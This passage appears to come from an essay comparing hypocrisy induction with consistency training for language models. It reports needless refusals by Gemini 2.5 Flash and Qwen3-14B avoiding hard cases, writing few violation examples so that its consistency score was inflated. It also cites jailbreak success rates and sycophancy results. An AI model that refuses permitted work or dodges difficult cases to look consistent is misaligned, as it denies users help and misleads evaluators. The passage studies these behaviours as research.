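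Models can also become more consistent by avoiding difficult cases. Pres and colleagues warn of models that grow so cautious that they never contradict themselves, and the needless refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash are a mild example. Wu and colleagues found a more striking one in Qwen3-14B, which agreed with its own earlier intentions 93.5 percent of the time. Only about 9 percent of the examples it had written were violations, instead of the intended half. When the researchers gave both kinds of example equal weight, its score fell to 67.6 percent. Reporting how often a model attempts hard cases, alongside how often it is consistent, would expose this avoidance.

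### The case against the analogy

The simplest objection is that careful developers would do all this anyway. Africa and Mani based their advice about testing on experiments with models, without drawing on social psychology. The warning about degenerate solutions is also familiar in machine learning, where systems often satisfy a badly chosen loss in unintended ways. If the human evidence only repeats these lessons, it adds little more than a vivid example.

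A deeper objection is that a language model may not hold a standard that it could be hypocritical about. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of their own traits do not match their behavior, and argues that the traits probably reflect surface patterns in text rather than motives. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' stated values agreed better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios when the models could give neutral answers about their values. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, agreement fell to near zero or below. A person's view of saving water is presumably steadier. If the 95 percent in the toy example would be 70 percent under a different wording, using it as the standard would be fairly arbitrary.

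Whether the standard is the model's own also seems to matter less than the analogy predicts. Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jailbreaks in the first test set then succeeded 11.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent after training on its own replies, but the model answered more of the harmless requests. Targets written by another model did much worse for sycophancy, where they came from the far weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the general knowledge score from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. The quality of the targets is a more likely explanation for this than who wrote them.

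These objections are strong enough that developers should not choose a training method because it resembles hypocrisy induction. But the analogy does make one prediction that ordinary practice does not. Training a model to argue for a standard should make training on its lapses more effective. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on essays in favor of disclosing errors, a second on corrected examples of its own failures to disclose, a third on both, and a fourth on neither. If the third copy disclosed no more errors in new tasks than the second, the advocacy step would have no counterpart in training.
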